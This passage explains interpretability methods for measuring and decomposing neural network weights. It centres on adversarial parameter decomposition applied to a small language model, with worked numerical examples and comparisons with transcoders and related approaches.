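Other researchers had already measured degeneracy on part of the data. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the local learning coefficient for this purpose. Their version varies the weights of one part of the network, such as an attention head, and measures the loss on any data the researcher chooses. Let vol(t) be the volume of nearby settings of that part for which the loss stays within t of its current value. Then

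λ = −log₂[vol(t/2)/vol(t)], in the limit as t goes to 0.

When the three-neuron network's own outputs are used as the correct answers, no small change to its third neuron affects the loss on x = 1, 2 and 4, so halving t leaves the volume the same and λ is 0. If x = 12 is added to the data, weight changes along one direction do affect the loss, and λ rises to 1/2.

Wang and colleagues applied this to a small language model with two induction heads. The heads had nearly identical coefficients on the ordinary training text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Removing that head harmed the model's predictions most on repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that it had partly specialized in code. They cannot guarantee that their estimates are accurate in transformers, but they have some reason to trust how the estimates rank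 the heads.

With this approach, the researcher has to choose both the part and the data, and the result is a number. Parameter decomposition searches for the parts and for the inputs that need them. It also makes a larger change to the weights. At x = 4, the third neuron's bias can move slightly away from −10 without any effect, so the learning coefficient counts it as idle. But removing the bias means setting it to 0, which switches the neuron on and raises the output from 12 to 32. (Both decomposition methods from 2025 avoid this case by treating biases as always in use.)

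### How adversarial decomposition works

In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the stochastic method to a complete language model, with four layers and 67 million weights. They call the new version adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c·v_cᵀ + Δ, summed over the pieces c.

Each piece takes the dot product of the incoming activations h with a direction v_c, then adds that multiple of a direction u_c to the matrix's output. Adding the remainder Δ makes the pieces sum exactly to the original matrix. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so there are many ways to split it.

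A separate network then takes the model's activations as input and predicts the causal importance g of every piece at every token position. An importance of 1 means the piece must be kept, and 0 means any fraction of it should be removable without affecting the model's output. Judging by its dimensions, this second network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model.

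The importances set limits on the masks, the numbers by which VPD multiplies the pieces:

m = g + (1 − g)·r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1.

The mask can be anything from g to 1, so if g is 0.4, it can be anything from 0.4 to 1. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0, so its mask can be anything from 0 to 1. VPD runs the model with the masked matrices and compares its next-token probabilities with the original model's using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

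Training adjusts the pieces and the importance network together to reduce a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalizes | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence when r is chosen to do as much damage as possible | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence when r is random | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | importance, added up over all pieces | 0.0002 |
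| Frequency minimality | pieces that are important at many positions | 0.0001 |
| Remainder size | the squared entries of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The frequency term is there because a single rank-one piece can contain two unrelated calculations. It multiplies the number of positions at which a piece is important by roughly the logarithm of that number. A piece that is important at 512 positions has a penalty of 512 × log₂513, or about 4,609. Splitting it into two pieces that are each important at 256 positions lowers the total penalty to about 4,099.

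The adversarial term is the main addition to the stochastic method. Random masks rarely produce the worst combinations of removals, so a decomposition can do well on average and still fail badly on some combinations. VPD searches for these by repeatedly adjusting r in the direction that increases the KL divergence.

These penalties should preserve rare facts better than a threshold on average curvature would. If only one position in 10,000 needs a piece, keeping that piece improves the average output very little, but it also adds very little to the importance penalty, which applies only at that position.

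### Why removal has to work in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues reject the simpler test of removing all the unused pieces at once and checking that the output stays the same, because it can fail when pieces cancel. Suppose one piece raises an output by 12 and another lowers it by 12. Removing both changes nothing, so the simpler test could count both as unused. But removing either one alone changes the output by 12, so VPD counts both as important.

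Whether two weights cancel in this way depends on how one splits the matrix. Suppose two identical neurons have activation h and readout weights of 4 and −4. With one piece per neuron, the pieces contribute 4h and −4h, and both are important. A single piece containing both weights contributes 4h − 4h = 0, so one can remove it on every input. The importance penalty is lower for this second split.

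Splitting across neurons also helps with duplicate neurons, which single-neuron ablation made look so different. One can write two of their equivalent sets of readout weights as

(1, 2) = (1.5, 1.5) + (−0.5, 0.5)

(0, 3) = (1.5, 1.5) + (−1.5, 1.5).

The last part of each sum always gives zero, and the remaining part is the same for both networks. VPD's penalties allow this shared description but do not require it, because leaving (1, 2) whole also needs only one important piece.

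The other argument for the stricter test concerns a decomposition that is really a lookup table. Imagine a network that adds two numbers with the weights (1, 1). Someone who knows only its outputs could invent a piece for each training input:

- For the input (3, 5), the piece (0, 1.6) gives the right answer, 8.
- For the input (2, 4), the piece (3, 0) gives the right answer, 6.
- A leftover piece, (−2, −0.6), makes the three add up to (1, 1).

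Each input needs only its own piece, and the pieces sum exactly to the original weights, but they don't perform addition. The piece for (3, 5) multiplies the second number by 1.6, and the piece for (2, 4) triples the first number. Removing all the unused pieces together would not reveal the problem, but restoring the piece for (2, 4) while the network processes (3, 5) does, because the output becomes 17 instead of 8. Braun and colleagues described a similar case in 2025, with a set of unrelated expert networks in place of the invented pieces.

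The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations of different inputs. If one set of pieces explains the first input and another explains the second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Without that property, a researcher could explain many inputs separately without explaining the model as a whole.

Given the text "< u , v", the language model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found a set of 14 pieces that was enough for this prediction when they removed everything else at once. The same 14 failed completely under adversarial masks, and the set that worked under such masks was much larger.

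Allowing pieces to be removed in any combination should also discourage feature splitting, in which a method given more pieces divides one general calculation into narrower ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times the usual number of pieces, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, by the count used for this test. In transcoders, a rival method that works with activations, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

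### The pieces of a 67-million-parameter model

VPD started with 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 attention and feedforward matrices and ended with 9,972 in use. On average, 205 of them had an importance above zero at a token position, with layer averages ranging from 19 in the second layer to 92 in the fourth. The table shows the model's loss on new text when it runs on the pieces without the remainder. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

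| Masks | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 20%, which is modest for a description that uses 2% of the pieces at each position. But the loss falls slowly late in training, so by the other measure the 205 pieces recover only about an eighth of the training. The loss is also lower when random masks leave the unimportant pieces partly in place than when those pieces are missing, so together they still contribute something.

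Many pieces have a recognizable role. One piece of a query matrix and one of a key matrix in the second layer, each important at more than 96% of positions, together direct attention to recent tokens. They do this in several heads at once, and removing the query piece greatly weakened the effect. The contribution of such a pair to the attention score between tokens m and n is

(v_Q·x_m)·(u_Qᵀ·R·u_K)·(v_K·x_n),

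where R is the rotation that encodes the distance between the tokens. This product stays the same under any matrix that one can insert between queries and keys without changing the model, so a description in terms of pairs leaves out that arbitrary choice of coordinates.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a piece that is active at the start of emoticons, changing its output so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. They chose this case because a few pieces seemed to be involved only with emoticons. The edit worked, which supports their account of the piece, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects.

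### When unused pieces still matter

By the definition of causal importance, no combination of removals limited to unimportant pieces should change the output. The adversarial search tests this directly, and the damage grows with the number of steps it takes:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

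For comparison, the KL divergence from the original predictions to uniform guessing among the model's 50,277 tokens is at most 10.8. Some ways of reducing the pieces that VPD judged unimportant therefore leave the model far worse than one that ignores its input. The figure of 205 pieces per position holds for random removals and weak searches, but the other pieces do not meet the strict definition of unused.

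Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. Many researchers believe that networks store more circuits than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Circuits that share neurons then disturb each other slightly, even when not in use. Suppose that 10,000 unused pieces each push an output up or down by 0.01, at random. Together they shift it by about 1. If an adversary removes every piece that pushes down, about 5,000 pieces that push up remain, and the shift grows to about 50. Someone interpreting the network would still want to call these pieces unused, because only someone trying to cause damage would choose that combination.

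For this reason, the tests in the table required the adversary to use the same values of r for all 128 text sequences in a batch, so that it had to find faults common to many inputs. Noise that differs from one input to the next is hard to exploit with shared values, so the divergence of 40.2 probably reflects some real defects in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is achievable. Part of the divergence may also come from testing rank-one pieces separately, which lets the adversary break up groups of pieces that belong to one mechanism.

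They do not know how much robustness is enough, and suggest judging it by the removals that someone would want to make. To erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, one would remove the pieces that are important for text about biology and expect the model to behave as before on everything else. They concede that circuits causing slight interference are somewhat involved in the output, so a description that omits them is mostly, but not completely, faithful. This standard is sensible for practical work, and it makes "unused" depend on a tolerance and a set of planned interventions as well as on the input.

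### Matching outputs or matching activations

A transcoder replaces one of the model's feedforward layers with a much wider one in which only a few units are active at a time. Researchers usually train it to reproduce all of the original layer's output, including activity that later layers ignore. VPD compares only the final predictions, so it can leave such activity out.

The linear network whose readout cancels one of its inputs shows the difference. Its first layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₂), and readout weights of 1 and −1 reduce this to x₁. The first layer can be split into a piece that maps x₁ to (x₁, 0) and another that maps x₂ to (x₂, x₂). The readout turns (x₂, x₂) into zero, so the second piece never affects the output, and VPD's penalties would push its importance to zero. A method that matched the first layer's activations would need that piece whenever x₂ was not zero.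 Leaving it out helps explain how the network computes its output, but would mislead someone who wanted to know what the hidden layer contains.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose not to train VPD to match the language model's hidden activations, because an exact match would include the interference between circuits. VPD still reproduced the activations fairly well. Under random masks, the mean squared error was 0.41, compared with 0.33 when they added a training term to reduce it directly. The error rose to 0.85 when they used the importances themselves as masks. The unimportant pieces thus account for a good deal of hidden activity but affect the predictions much less.

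If only the outputs are matched, the parts might reach the right answer by a different computation. Braun and colleagues sometimes matched hidden activations in the attribution method to prevent this. The problem has occurred with transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some transcoders on final outputs, replacing all four feedforward layers together. In one version, each transcoder received the original model's activations. In the other, it received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The first version raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested as it was trained, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when tested under the other version's conditions. For the second version, the increases were as little as 0.32 and 1.6 to 2.2. The transcoders trained with errors had learned to compensate for them instead of reproducing each layer's calculation.

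VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under either condition. Its pieces have to sum to the original weights and work under many masks, which leaves less room for compensation. This result is better evidence for VPD than the main comparison, where VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders for a given number of active parts. There, the transcoders were trained on activations and VPD on outputs, and VPD's lead disappeared once both were trained on outputs.

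Matching activations does give more repeatable results. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method several times from different random starts and matched every part with its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the average match was:

| Method | Average match between runs |
|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |
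| Transcoders trained on final outputs | 0.44 |
| VPD, directions that pieces read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions that pieces write | 0.48 |
| VPD, complete pieces | 0.28 |

Some of the disagreement between VPD runs could be harmless. If the model always uses two pieces of a matrix together, only their sum matters, and there are many ways to divide that sum. But grouping the pieces into larger components raised the match between runs only from 0.28 to 0.32, though Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune the grouping carefully. They suggest that there may be a whole space of equally good decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms. The choice of decomposition would then be degenerate, even though the aim was to find a description free of degeneracy.

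Weights alone do not determine which of the many possible splits corresponds to what the model does. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that activations can supply the missing constraint. Their method learns a single code that describes the model's activations and switches the weight pieces on and off. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix under study. They also argue that training on the model's final output gives poor guidance in deeper models, because the training signal must pass back through every later layer.

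They tested one matrix in each of three larger models by asking a language model to pick out the odd example among five, four of which activated the same piece. In Gemma-2-2B, the language model chose correctly 62% of the time for their pieces and 20% for VPD's, which is no better than chance. On the 67-million-parameter model, VPD's pieces had done about as well as ordinary transcoders once Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1. VPD's poor result on Gemma-2-2B may therefore reflect how hard it is to apply to larger models.

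Pieces that are easy to recognize may not be the ones the model uses. Like a transcoder, the method of Cao and colleagues has to reproduce activity that never reaches the output. Its training does not require the pieces to sum to the original weights or to be removable in any combination, because the corresponding VPD losses had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Without those requirements, its training does not rule out a lookup table.
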